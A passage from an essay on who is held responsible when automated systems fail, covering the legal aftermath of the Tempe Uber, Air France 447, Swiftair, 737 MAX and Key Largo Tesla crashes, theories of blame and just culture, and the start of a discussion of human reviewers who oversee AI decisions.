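Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) agreed to review it "for a charging decision only". In her letter of 4 March, she found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. Polk also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez further.

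The NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture eight months after that letter. Ten months later, in September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony.

In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports the arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had been inevitable.

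The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. The authorities said she was watching *The Voice*, a television show, on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone. If her lawyers were right, the distraction came partly from her employer. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide which account was true.

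Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family and avoided a civil trial. The driver took the criminal blame, and no court ruled on the company's conduct. Uber's reputation still suffered. It withdrew its test cars from Arizona, whose governor had barred it from further testing, and other companies slowed their programmes.

The Tempe crash fits Elish's definition only in part. Vasquez had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, so she had more control than the 0.2-second warning suggests, and the crash also damaged the technology's reputation. But only Vasquez, the person nearest the controls, was held criminally responsible. The same happened to the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot that ran a red light in California in December 2019 and killed two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what Newsday describes as probably the first felony case against someone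 using a partly automated driving system. He pleaded no contest and received probation. Tesla faced no charges.

### Air France and Airbus: the acquittal

The pilots of Air France 447 died in the crash, so prosecutors could not charge them. Investigating judges dismissed the case against two companies in August 2019, but the Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision in May 2021 and sent both companies to trial. After nine weeks of evidence in late 2022, the prosecutors concluded they could not establish guilt.

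The trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus on 17 April 2023, although it found that both had been negligent. Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), a Reuters story, counts four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France, while Firstpost's *Court acquits Air France, Airbus over 2009 Rio-Paris crash* counts two by the airline. Airbus had not replaced the type of probe involved in earlier incidents or identified a pattern in different airlines' reports. Its cockpit display also gave pilots less detail about the fault than the aircraft was sending to engineers on the ground. Air France had not done enough to remind its pilots of the earlier incidents.

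The court acquitted Airbus and Air France because causation was not certain. "A probable causal link isn't sufficient to characterize an offense," said the judge, Sylvie Daunis. She still held both companies responsible in civil law for the damage, a result that a lawyer for the families summarised as "responsible, but not guilty". The same distinction applies to the ferry accident. If the officer's training had covered the loss of an engine, he would probably have chosen the right control, and that might be a good reason to make the ferry company pay compensation. But he might have made the same mistake anyway, so it does not prove that the gap in his training caused the passenger's death.

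### Air France and Airbus: the conviction

The public prosecutor's office appealed ten days later, although it had sought an acquittal at the trial. The court of appeal heard the case from September to November 2025, and this time the prosecutors asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the court found both companies guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", which goes further than its published reasoning.

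Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) sets out six faults. Airbus committed four:

- It did not give crews a message explaining the origin of the failure within the first seconds, though incidents involving all three probes had already occurred.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts thought that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
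- It kept the loss of airspeed readings in the category "major", when "hazardous" would have led to corrective measures and allowed the aircraft to be grounded.
- It delayed passing on what it knew to the airlines, which held up decisions about training.

Air France committed the other two faults. Its training did not prepare crews for what happened on flight 447, and it made too little use of its crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009.

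The court found, in nearly the same words for each fault, that it had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to creating the situation in which the deaths occurred. This reasoning overcame the obstacle of 2023, because a fault can be several steps away from a death and still be certain to have contributed to it. The defence had argued that the pilots' errors alone caused the accident and so broke the causal chain between the companies and the deaths. The court rejected this argument after examining the evidence. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred".

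Some of the six faults support that conclusion better than others. The first two support it only if the crew would have read the new message or remembered the new procedure, and then acted on it. That is open to doubt, because BEA found that none of the thirteen earlier crews it studied had carried out the existing procedure. The training fault supports the conclusion better. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) quotes Air France's representative saying that the company could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary".

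The fault about the category is the strongest because it does not depend on what the pilots did. If the aircraft had been grounded, it could not have stalled over the Atlantic. Boeing similarly rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which made a single sensor acceptable. In both cases, the way engineers classified a failure determined how much protection the crew had.

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the prosecutors' position at the first trial and the acquittal. Air France said that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability. According to Airways, the Court of Cassation will decide whether the court of appeal applied the law correctly, without reopening the facts. It can uphold the conviction, annul it or order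 another trial. French lawyers told Reuters that this could take years (*Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*).

Reuters estimates that each fine equals a few minutes of the company's revenue, so the conviction matters mostly for reputation. The pilots' union SNPL had joined the case as a civil party because it objected to pilots bearing sole responsibility. In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the union welcomed the ruling as confirmation that the crash was more than "an isolated human error".

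### Swiftair

Four months later, a Paris court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a crash with some of the same features. On 24 July 2014, a Swiftair MD-83 flying for Air Algérie from Ouagadougou to Algiers stalled at cruising altitude and crashed in northern Mali, killing all 116 people on board. Mali investigated with the help of France's BEA.

Ice blocked sensors on this aircraft too, though these measured pressure in the noses of the engines, not airspeed. The blockage comes first in the official list of causes, as Aviation Safety Network reproduces it. It made the engines appear to be producing more power than they were, so the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, held the thrust below what the aircraft needed to stay at 31,000 feet, and the aircraft slowed down. The crew reacted late to the falling speed, perhaps because they were busy avoiding a storm and having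 trouble communicating with air traffic control. They then failed to react to the airframe shaking, the stick shaker and the stall warning, and did not make the control inputs needed to recover.

Air France 447's automation disconnected with an alarm when the plane's sensors iced up, but the Swiftair flight's automation kept operating on false data, much as the ferry's autopilot kept steering while an engine failed. The Swiftair crew had left the engines' anti-icing system off, but investigators also found that the written procedure for switching it on did not suit this kind of icing. They could not fully explain the crew's actions because the cockpit recording was faulty and damaged, according to Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems*.

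On 28 September 2026 the court fined Swiftair €225,000, again the maximum. It found that negligence in training the crew had "contributed with certainty" to the accident, allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports. The court of appeal had applied nearly the same test in May. Dominican Republic Post's *Paris court finds Swiftair guilty over 2014 Mali crash that killed 116* (2026), republished from Al Jazeera, reports that the captain had not completed an adequate proficiency check and that the crew had not made the refresher flights required after a period of inactivity. Swiftair replied that it had followed the safety rules and that the trial should never have taken place, because a Spanish court had already dismissed the case. The company had ten days to appeal.

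A conviction for poor training does not clear the pilots, because in these judgments the case against the company depends on their errors. The court could hold Swiftair responsible only because the crew had handled the emergency badly. If the crew had coped, that would have shown that the training was good enough. The same is true of Air France's first fault.

### The criminal case against Boeing

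American prosecutors charged Boeing with fraud, not with causing the deaths in the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2021 the Justice Department accused the company of conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing met certain terms for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead and $243.6 million to the government as a criminal penalty.

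The Justice Department attributed the deception to two of Boeing's technical pilots. It prosecuted one of them, Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. His lawyers called him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth deliberated for less than two hours and acquitted him on all four remaining counts. Prosecutors charged nobody else at the company. Forkner worked at the blunt end, but like an operator, he was the person closest to one visible failure and had not designed the system.

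Relatives of the dead challenged the agreement with Boeing. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that they were victims of the company's crime. He reasoned that without the deception, the FAA would have required better training, which would have enabled the pilots to respond to MCAS. The Paris Court of Appeal later similarly reasoned that a company's failure to inform had left pilots without the right preparation and so led to deaths.

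The prosecution ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the terms in December. In May 2025 the two sides agreed that Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. Relatives then asked a federal appeals court to revive the case.

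In 2019, Boeing's chief executive pointed to procedures that the pilots had not completed. But in civil litigation in November 2021, the company accepted sole liability for compensating the families of those who died on Ethiopian Airlines 302, and no longer argued that the pilots or the airline should share the cost. In return, the families gave up their claims for punitive damages.

### Benavides v. Tesla

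In the Tempe case, nobody decided how to divide the fault between the driver and the company. On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a Tesla crash between the driver and Tesla.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

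The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

Tesla's total = 0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs before the trial. The jury blamed both the driver and Tesla. It considered the driver twice as much at fault, but Tesla faced by far the larger bill, so the payments don't reflect how the jury divided the blame. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had already said that it would appeal.

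### Charges, payments and delays

| Accident | Criminal charges | Who paid | Time to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Driver pleaded guilty; none against Uber | Uber, by settlement | 5 years 4 months, to the plea |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airbus and Air France convicted; further appeals announced | Both fined; Air France also paid compensation | Almost 17 years |
| Swiftair, 2014 | Swiftair convicted | Swiftair fined | 12 years 2 months |
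| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Boeing's case dismissed; Forkner acquitted | Boeing | 7 years from the first crash, to the dismissal |
| Key Largo, 2019 | None against Tesla | Driver settled; verdict of $243 million against Tesla | 6 years 3 months, to the verdict |

### Dead pilots and surviving operators

In the cases in the table, prosecutors pursued companies when the operators were dead and an operator when she was alive. This is partly because the dead cannot stand trial, so the cases don't show how prosecutors would have treated the pilots if they had survived.

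In June 1988 an Airbus A320 crashed into trees during an air show at Habsheim, in Alsace, and three passengers died. The captain, Michel Asseline, survived and maintained that the aircraft had not responded properly to his commands. In 1997 a court convicted him of involuntary manslaughter, together with his copilot, two Air France officials and the president of the flying club that had organised the show. Asseline received the heaviest sentence, which included prison time. Prosecutors could not have charged Airbus or Air France, because France did not introduce criminal liability for companies until 1994. The surviving truck driver at Kerang, in Australia, also stood trial, but a jury acquitted him.

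A court convicted four Skyguide managers over the Überlingen collision. The controller had died before anyone stood trial, so nobody can tell whether he would have been tried too.

Legal differences between countries also affect the comparison. In France, a company that indirectly caused a death is easier to convict than a person, because the law requires a more serious fault to convict a person. Airways reports that some Brazilian relatives of the victims of flight 447 were disappointed that no executives faced charges. American prosecutors often settle with companies instead of trying them. Both Uber and Air France might therefore have faced less legal trouble in Arizona than in France.

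Operators who die in an accident also cannot answer accusations made outside the courtroom. Airbus and Air France blamed pilots who had died, and relatives of the Swiftair victims accused Swiftair of doing the same. Suzanne Aillot, vice-president of the relatives' association, told Radio France Internationale, in a report carried by allAfrica, that Swiftair had tried to blame the pilots, the autopilot and Boeing.

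### Are operators blamed early and companies late?

Who is held responsible depends on the kind of blame. Companies often pay first. Uber settled with Herzberg's family more than two years before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and Air France paid €17,500 per victim in 2009, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). But early payments are weak evidence of fault, because international law makes airlines compensate passengers' families up to a limit even if they did nothing wrong, and a company may settle to avoid a trial.

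French courts took a very long time to convict companies of crimes, but there is no matching record of operators being convicted early. Vasquez waited more than five years for her sentence. Uber learned in less than a year that it would not face charges, and the Justice Department charged Boeing a little over two years after the first MAX crash.

The order of public blame also varied. For two years after flight 447 disappeared, the main clue was a set of coded fault messages the aircraft had sent to the ground, which pointed to the probes. Attention turned to the pilots only after searchers recovered the flight recorders in 2011. Boeing directed attention to the MAX crews within weeks, but regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash.

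Differences in the evidence probably explain much of this. A cockpit recorder or a camera facing the driver captures what the operator did, second by second, and investigators can often read the recording within weeks of finding it. The evidence against a company is spread across years of incident reports, safety ratings and training records, and a prosecutor then has to connect the company's decisions to a death. The three French courts that ruled on Air France 447 and Swiftair all found the companies negligent, but disagreed about whether it was certain that the negligence had caused the deaths.

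## Whether system causes excuse the operator

After the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France, the president of the victims' association called the dead pilots "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). People often reason this way, from faults in a system to the innocence of its operator. Set out in full, the argument is:

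1. The harm came from failed interactions between the parts of a system.
2. The operator lacked adequate control over what happened, or adequate knowledge of it.
3. People are to blame for a harm only if they had adequate control and knowledge.
4. So the operator is not to blame for the harm.

The claims about control and knowledge are enough to support the conclusion. Failed interactions matter only as evidence that the operator lacked control or knowledge.

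### The premises

A failed interaction is often good evidence that the operator should be excused. Lion Air 610's captain did not know about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the manual. But an interaction can also fail because one party is careless. If the ferry's officer had muted the autopilot alarm so he could sleep, an analyst could correctly record an absent transaction between the alarm and the officer, but the officer would still be to blame.

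Control and knowledge come in degrees and change from moment to moment, so the argument depends mostly on what "adequate" means. It can reasonably be taken to mean that the operator had a fair chance to avoid the harm, given what people in that job can be expected to notice and do. The safety driver in Tempe probably had a fair chance in the five seconds before the car's alert, but she had none in the 0.2 seconds after it.

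The third premise states the usual conditions for moral blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences, and that technology complicates this picture. The premise is also more plausible if amended to require a fair chance to avoid the harm either at the time or earlier, because an officer who is drunk on watch has little control when the alarm sounds but had control when he started drinking.

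The amended argument is sound for some operators but not for others, and nobody can tell which just from the fact that the system failed.

### Other causes and other crews

One objection to excusing the operator is that an accident can have both system and individual causes. If, as Woods and Sarter hold, an accident has several contributors that were each necessary, the operator's action may be one of them. Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another. When a mechanic fits faulty brakes and the driver speeds, both can be fully to blame for the crash.

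Defenders of the systems view can accept this and reply that the system changes what anyone can fairly expect of the operator. In *Questioning the Foundations of Traditional Safety Engineering*, a chapter of *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) observes that operators must depart from written procedures when conditions change. People think operators are doing their job if their understanding of the situation turns out to be right, but often blame them if it turns out to be wrong, even when it was reasonable given the information they had. Blame then depends on how things turned out rather than on how well the operator decided.

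Leveson calls operator behaviour a product of the environment in which it occurs. This is a sensible view for engineers to take, because changing a display prevents more errors than telling people to be careful. But it is too broad to serve as an excuse, since it would also excuse a drunk officer.

One crew's success does not make it fair to expect every crew to succeed, though people also object that another crew might have coped. The TAM crew recovered from iced probes in 2003, and the evening crew of the Lion Air aircraft landed it safely. In a 1978 case the English judge Lord Denning ruled that in some jobs a single failure to meet the required standard of skill justifies dismissal. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, a chapter of his book on organisational accidents, Reason (1997) replies that all pilots and control room operators sometimes make mistakes, so under this rule they should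 all be dismissed.

A handful of successes also says little about how often crews would fail. BEA found thirteen earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings and kept control. Suppose that one crew in ten would lose control in that situation. The chance that thirteen crews in a row would cope is

0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25

so the record is compatible with a failure rate that no regulator would accept. It is also compatible with a much lower rate, in which case the crew of flight 447 did something unusual. A task that defeats one crew in ten is badly designed, even if the other nine crews think the tenth flew poorly.

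### Excuses for designers and managers

The hardest objection to answer is that the argument excuses everyone. Leveson draws on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who stressed that most decisions are sound by local standards, given the time, budget and incentives of the people making them. Several such decisions can be dangerous in combination, but nobody making one of them can easily see this. This is as true of an engineer rating the severity of a failure or a manager planning next year's training as it is of a pilot. If partial knowledge and pressure excuse the pilot, they seem to excuse the engineer and the manager too, which leaves a responsibility gap.

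In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) criticises organisations that give practitioners too little authority and then hold them accountable for the results, but adds that the managers may have faced similar conflicts themselves. Some other writers excuse only the operator, explaining an operator's mistake by the pressures of the job and a manager's by greed or indifference.

One reply is that the excuse is stronger for some parties than for others. The copilots of Air France 447 had about four minutes, at night, with misleading displays. Airbus had months in which to study reports of iced probes, request more data and consult outside experts. Having more time and options makes ignorance harder to excuse. This reply works well against a company as a whole, but less well against any single employee, who may have read only one of the reports.

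Another reply is to accept that nobody may be to blame and ask who should fix the problem. Dekker calls this forward-looking accountability, while backward-looking accountability ends in punishment. Floridi proposes dropping the requirement of fault.

### Local rationality and the substitution test

To sort excusable acts from inexcusable ones, investigators need something more specific than "adequate control". Two ideas are in common use.

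The local rationality principle holds that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals and resources at the time. A definition quoted in a pilots' forum thread, *Norfolk Island Ditching ATSB Report*, traces the principle to Herbert Simon's 1969 work. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, an investigator should look for conflicting goals, unwritten rules, demands on attention and organisational pressures, and check whether information was noticeable or merely available.

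This method explains why people acted as they did, but it cannot show whether they were to blame, because blameworthy actions can also make sense to the person at the time. The drunk officer's decision to take his last drink is an example.

The substitution test, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston, is meant to help determine whether an operator deserves blame. An investigator imagines replacing the operator with someone in the same line of work with comparable qualifications and experience, and asks whether that person would probably have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blame is inappropriate. Reason also suggests asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done something similar.

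Reason made the test one step in a decision tree:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it is sabotage or something like it.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, blame is high, though a medical reason reduces it. In 1975 the copilot of a Boeing 747 approaching Nairobi misheard an altitude while taking unauthorised medicine for a tapeworm, and the aircraft came within little more than 200 feet of the ground.
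3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear, correct and workable, the act may have been reckless. If it wasn't, the system induced the violation.
4. Would a comparable person have done the same? If so, the error is blameless, although someone with a history of such errors may need training.
5. If not, were there gaps in the person's training, selection or experience? If so, the system largely induced the error. If there were none, it may have been negligent.

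The last question can excuse someone who fails the substitution test. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. A properly trained technician would have done the work differently, so he fails the test. But Reason considers him largely blameless because he was mostly self-taught and nobody had supervised him adequately.

Reason estimates that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless, on the basis of experience and not of a count.

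### An alarm that is false 95 times in 100

An operator works alone at night in the control room of a fuel depot. A computer fills the tanks and stops the flow to each one when it is full. If the level goes too high, an alarm sounds. Of the last 100 alarms, 95 were false. In the other five, the tank was too full, but the computer stopped the flow before anything spilled. The written rule requires the operator to walk to the tank and read a gauge after every alarm, which takes 15 minutes.

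One night the operator silences an alarm without checking and keeps dealing with a faulty pump. This time the computer does not stop the flow. The tank overflows, the fuel catches fire and a tanker driver dies.

The operator was right to think that the alarm was probably false. Whether it was reasonable to ignore it depends on how much time checking takes. If the alarm sounds twice a week, checking takes half an hour a week, which is little time to spend on catching a real overflow one time in 20. If it sounds 12 times in a 12-hour shift, checking takes three hours, during which nobody watches the other tanks.

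At the busy depot, the decision tree favours the operator. The operator was sober and did not intend the fire. They knowingly broke the rule by silencing the alarm, but the rule was unworkable, so the system induced the violation. If the logs show that most of the other night operators also silence alarms without checking, the operator passes the substitution test.

At the quiet depot the same act looks reckless, because the rule was easy to follow. It would look reckless even if every colleague ignored the alarm too. The substitution test alone would clear all of them, since it compares people with common practice, which can be careless. So it makes sense to ask about the procedure first, as Reason does.

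The 95% figure also hides two things. One is the difference between ignoring an alarm and ignoring all of them. If the 12 alarms in a shift are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

An operator who never checks will therefore miss a real alarm on nearly half of all nights and rely on the computer each time.

The other is whatever else the operator could see. Suppose a second gauge on the control room screen reads high in 90% of real cases and 10% of false ones. If it was reading high that night, the chance that the alarm was real was

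(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Ignoring a one-in-three chance of an overflow is much harder to excuse, if the operator had time to look at the gauge.

Hindsight bias can distort the substitution test, because colleagues who know about the fire may overestimate how carefully they would have acted. An investigator could reduce this bias by showing them the records up to the alarm, without mentioning the fire, and asking what they would do next.

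Investigators should apply the same test to the depot's manager, who saw monthly figures showing that 95% of the alarms were false and could have ordered a new sensor. The manager fails the test if managers of similar depots replaced such sensors. If head office had refused the money, investigators should examine head office next. Partial knowledge excuses the manager less than the operator, because the manager had months to act on the figures and the operator had one busy night.

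### Who draws the line

A just culture is a policy of not punishing people for honest mistakes, so that they will report them, while still punishing recklessness. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

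Dekker accepts the aim but thinks that such definitions leave out the main problem. Every question in Reason's tree requires someone to make a further judgment, such as whether a rule was workable. People may also disagree about whether the same training was inadequate or standard for the industry. Dekker therefore thinks that who gets to draw the line matters more than where they draw it.

At the depot, the company might draw it. The company also chose to keep the old sensor, so it would benefit from a finding that the operator was reckless. Dekker considers several alternatives to leaving the decision to ordinary prosecutors and courts:

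- A judge of instruction can review a prosecutor's case before it goes ahead and weigh the interests of the rest of the industry.
- A prosecutor who works within the safety regulator will understand the job better. But the regulator may have overseen the company badly and have its own reasons for blaming an individual.
- A professional disciplinary board brings expertise, but it may sacrifice a member to protect the profession from outside interference.

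Dekker also makes the more radical claim that culpability comes from how people describe an act, not from the act itself. His example is a surgeon in New Zealand who faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. The same deaths could also be described as a problem of training, of checks on doctors who move between countries, or of a hospital that gave him medical students as assistants instead of regular junior staff.

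These descriptions suggest different remedies, but they can all be true even if the surgeon was careless. If nothing about an act made it culpable or innocent, nobody could ever blame the wrong person, and Elish's complaint that people misattribute responsibility would have no basis. Dekker can argue against biased judges without the radical claim, because it is enough that these judgments are difficult and that the people making them often have something to gain.

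### Blame as an obstacle to learning

Leveson and Dekker also oppose blame because of its effects. Dekker argues that the threat of prosecution stops people from reporting errors, but not from making them. He cites a 50% fall in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit recording of a 1995 crash to charge the pilots, and other pilots began disabling their recorders. After a 1999 pipeline explosion in Washington State, employees who feared prosecution refused to answer safety investigators' questions.

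Reason describes the opposite policy at British Airways, which rarely disciplined pilots over reported incidents. Between 1990 and 1995, the number of reports more than tripled. From early 1993 to early 1995, reports of severe and high-risk events fell by two-thirds. Other changes at the airline could have contributed to both trends.

This evidence is about whether punishment is useful, and it can be unwise to blame an operator who deserves it. Even if the operator at the quiet depot was reckless, the company might learn more about its alarms by promising not to dismiss anyone who admits to ignoring them.

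Critics reply that leniency also does harm. After mechanics mishandled oxygen generators, causing the 1996 ValuJet crash, the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported criminal charges, arguing that people need some fear of prosecution to do their jobs properly. Other critics suspect that professionals who blame "the system" want to escape the liability that other citizens face. Reason, whose model did much to turn attention to organisations, also rejects a "no-blame" culture. He argues that workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and lose faith in a company that lets them get away with it.

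Dekker answers that operators can be free from blame and still be accountable. However well an organisation designs its system, operators still have to make some difficult decisions themselves. He calls this their discretionary space, and he thinks they remain responsible for what they do in it. He wants them to give a full account of what happened and help to fix it. This is a good answer for conscientious people, but it offers little protection against someone who gives a full account and then does the same thing again.

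Companies can benefit from leniency too. Dekker concedes that rules protecting incident reports from prosecutors can also keep the reports from injured patients and their families, who may need them to show what a hospital did wrong. A just culture can also work against employees. An interviewee on AHRQ PSNet, a US patient safety site, says that Americans typically treat it as a way to hold employees accountable without stopping the flow of safety information.

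### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) considers cases in which a network of people and machines does harm through individually harmless actions. Nobody intended the harm, so nobody is responsible under a theory based only on intentions. Floridi proposes holding everyone whose actions contributed to the outcome fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. He models this on strict liability in law, under which the operator of a nuclear plant, for example, is liable for damage from the plant even if nobody proves negligence. Under his proposal, people can then escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved.

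Floridi compares holding everyone involved responsible to training a neural network. When the network produces a bad output, a correction passes back through all the nodes that produced it until the output improves. The aim of holding everyone responsible is to prevent harm, not to punish. If everyone knows in advance that they will be responsible, they have a reason to restrain themselves and each other.

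Two Dutch cases show how the scheme can vary. Traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three members of such a group responsible, not just the last to join, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. On one river the limit was three boats moored abreast. When a fourth tied up in 1931, the court held only that boat responsible, because it was much harder for the other three to correct the situation.

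Floridi rejects the premise that responsibility requires control and knowledge, so the argument for the operator's innocence fails under his proposal. He admits that this can be unfair to people who could have done nothing, and calls some such cases tragic. He defends the proposal partly by arguing that announcing the rule publicly gives people fair warning. He also accepts that the scheme might make people too cautious, and that a junior employee cannot challenge a bad policy as easily as a senior executive.

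The proposal's default rule would be hard on operators. It would hold the ferry's officer, who had ten seconds to act, as responsible as the engineers who designed the autopilot. The boats case suggests a better rule, which Floridi also allows, that assigns responsibility in proportion to each party's ability to avoid the harm. Because this rule takes control into account, it moves most of the responsibility towards the blunt end.

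The proposal also fits some accidents better than others, because it was designed for harmless actions that combine to cause harm. Keeping a sensor that is wrong 95% of the time is not obviously harmless, and Floridi says ordinary individual responsibility still applies to conduct that is wrong in itself.

### Shared and corporate responsibility

People share responsibility when each is answerable for a part in the same harm. The operator who ignored the alarm and the manager who kept the sensor could share responsibility without either one's part excusing the other's. Collective responsibility is broader because it can extend to every member of a group, including those who had no part in what the others did.

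Corporate responsibility belongs to an organisation as such. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company can be a moral agent because its procedures turn the acts of many employees into decisions of its own. Philip Pettit has used voting puzzles to show how such a decision can differ from what any member wanted. Suppose the fuel company will keep the old sensor only if three conditions hold, and three managers vote on them:

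| Manager | The computer will stop the flow | Operators have time to check | A new sensor can wait | Personal view: keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on each condition, it keeps the sensor, even though every manager thinks the sensor should be removed. The decision belongs more clearly to the company than to any one manager.

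Holding the company responsible helps with the objection that everyone has an excuse. A company can hold all the incident reports even if each employee has read only one, and it can change its procedures. But critics doubt that an organisation with no mind of its own can deserve blame, and corporate responsibility can also shield individuals from blame. The three managers, for example, accepted the voting procedure, and any of them could have pointed out the absurd result.

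### "Solely and entirely" responsible

The Paris Court of Appeal (Cour d'appel de Paris) applied something close to the excuse argument to the pilots of Air France 447 but refused to apply it to the companies. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), an AFP report, states that the court did not rule out pilot error but considered the pilots insufficiently prepared for an extremely complex failure. The presiding judge said that they "went as far as their abilities allowed, and nothing can be held against them". In its published reasoning, the court found that Air France's failure to inform its crews had prevented the pilots from reacting as needed. The court therefore accepted that the pilots had not reacted correctly, and explained this by the companies' faults.

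Reason's decision tree leads to a similar conclusion. Judging by what other crews did, the pilots pass the substitution test for missing the airspeed procedure but probably fail it for the sustained climb. The next question is whether their training was deficient. The court found that it was, which makes the climb a largely blameless error. "Nothing can be held against them" is still stronger than the evidence supports, because the monitoring pilot saw the climb and gave up control within seconds of taking it.

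The conviction corrects a moral crumple zone when read as a response to the companies' defence that the pilots alone had caused the crash. It moves responsibility to organisations that had more time, information and power over the probes and the training than the pilots did. The companies did not become a moral crumple zone themselves, because they had far more than limited control and convicting a manufacturer does not protect the reputation of its aircraft.

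The words "solely and entirely" are harder to defend. Dekker (2017), in the preface to a field guide for accident investigators, warns that "human error" can be given as the cause of a mishap under many labels, including loss of situation awareness and regulatory shortfalls. Blaming head office instead of the cockpit still assumes that the cause lies in one place. The word "solely" also leaves out the European regulator, which was still discussing the iced probes with Airbus and Air France in 2008.

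The phrase may partly reflect how criminal trials work. Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) names two defendants, and a criminal court decides the guilt of the parties before it, not everyone's share in an accident. The conviction also doesn't depend on the phrase. The court found that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, which allows for other contributors. Ethiopia's investigators had less reason to leave out the crew, because their task was to explain the accident and prevent another.

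If accountability is meant to change what happens next, the ruling may achieve little. Analysts told Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that it was unlikely to change regulators' views of the crash.

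## Human oversight of AI and how responsibility could match control

Laws and company policies often require a person to approve or monitor what an AI system produces. For example, a nurse may have to check a chatbot's advice about medicines, or a recruiter may have to approve a computer's rejections of job applicants. Writers on AI took up the idea of the moral crumple zone because these people can resemble the pilot of a highly automated aircraft, who does little of the work but is held responsible for the result.

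Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) writes that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system unless an organisation has set out which roles are accountable for what.

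### A reviewer with 48 seconds

Suppose a recruitment firm uses an AI system to accept or reject job applications, and a reviewer must approve every decision. She receives 600 decisions in an eight-hour shift:

8 × 3,600 seconds / 600 = 48 seconds each

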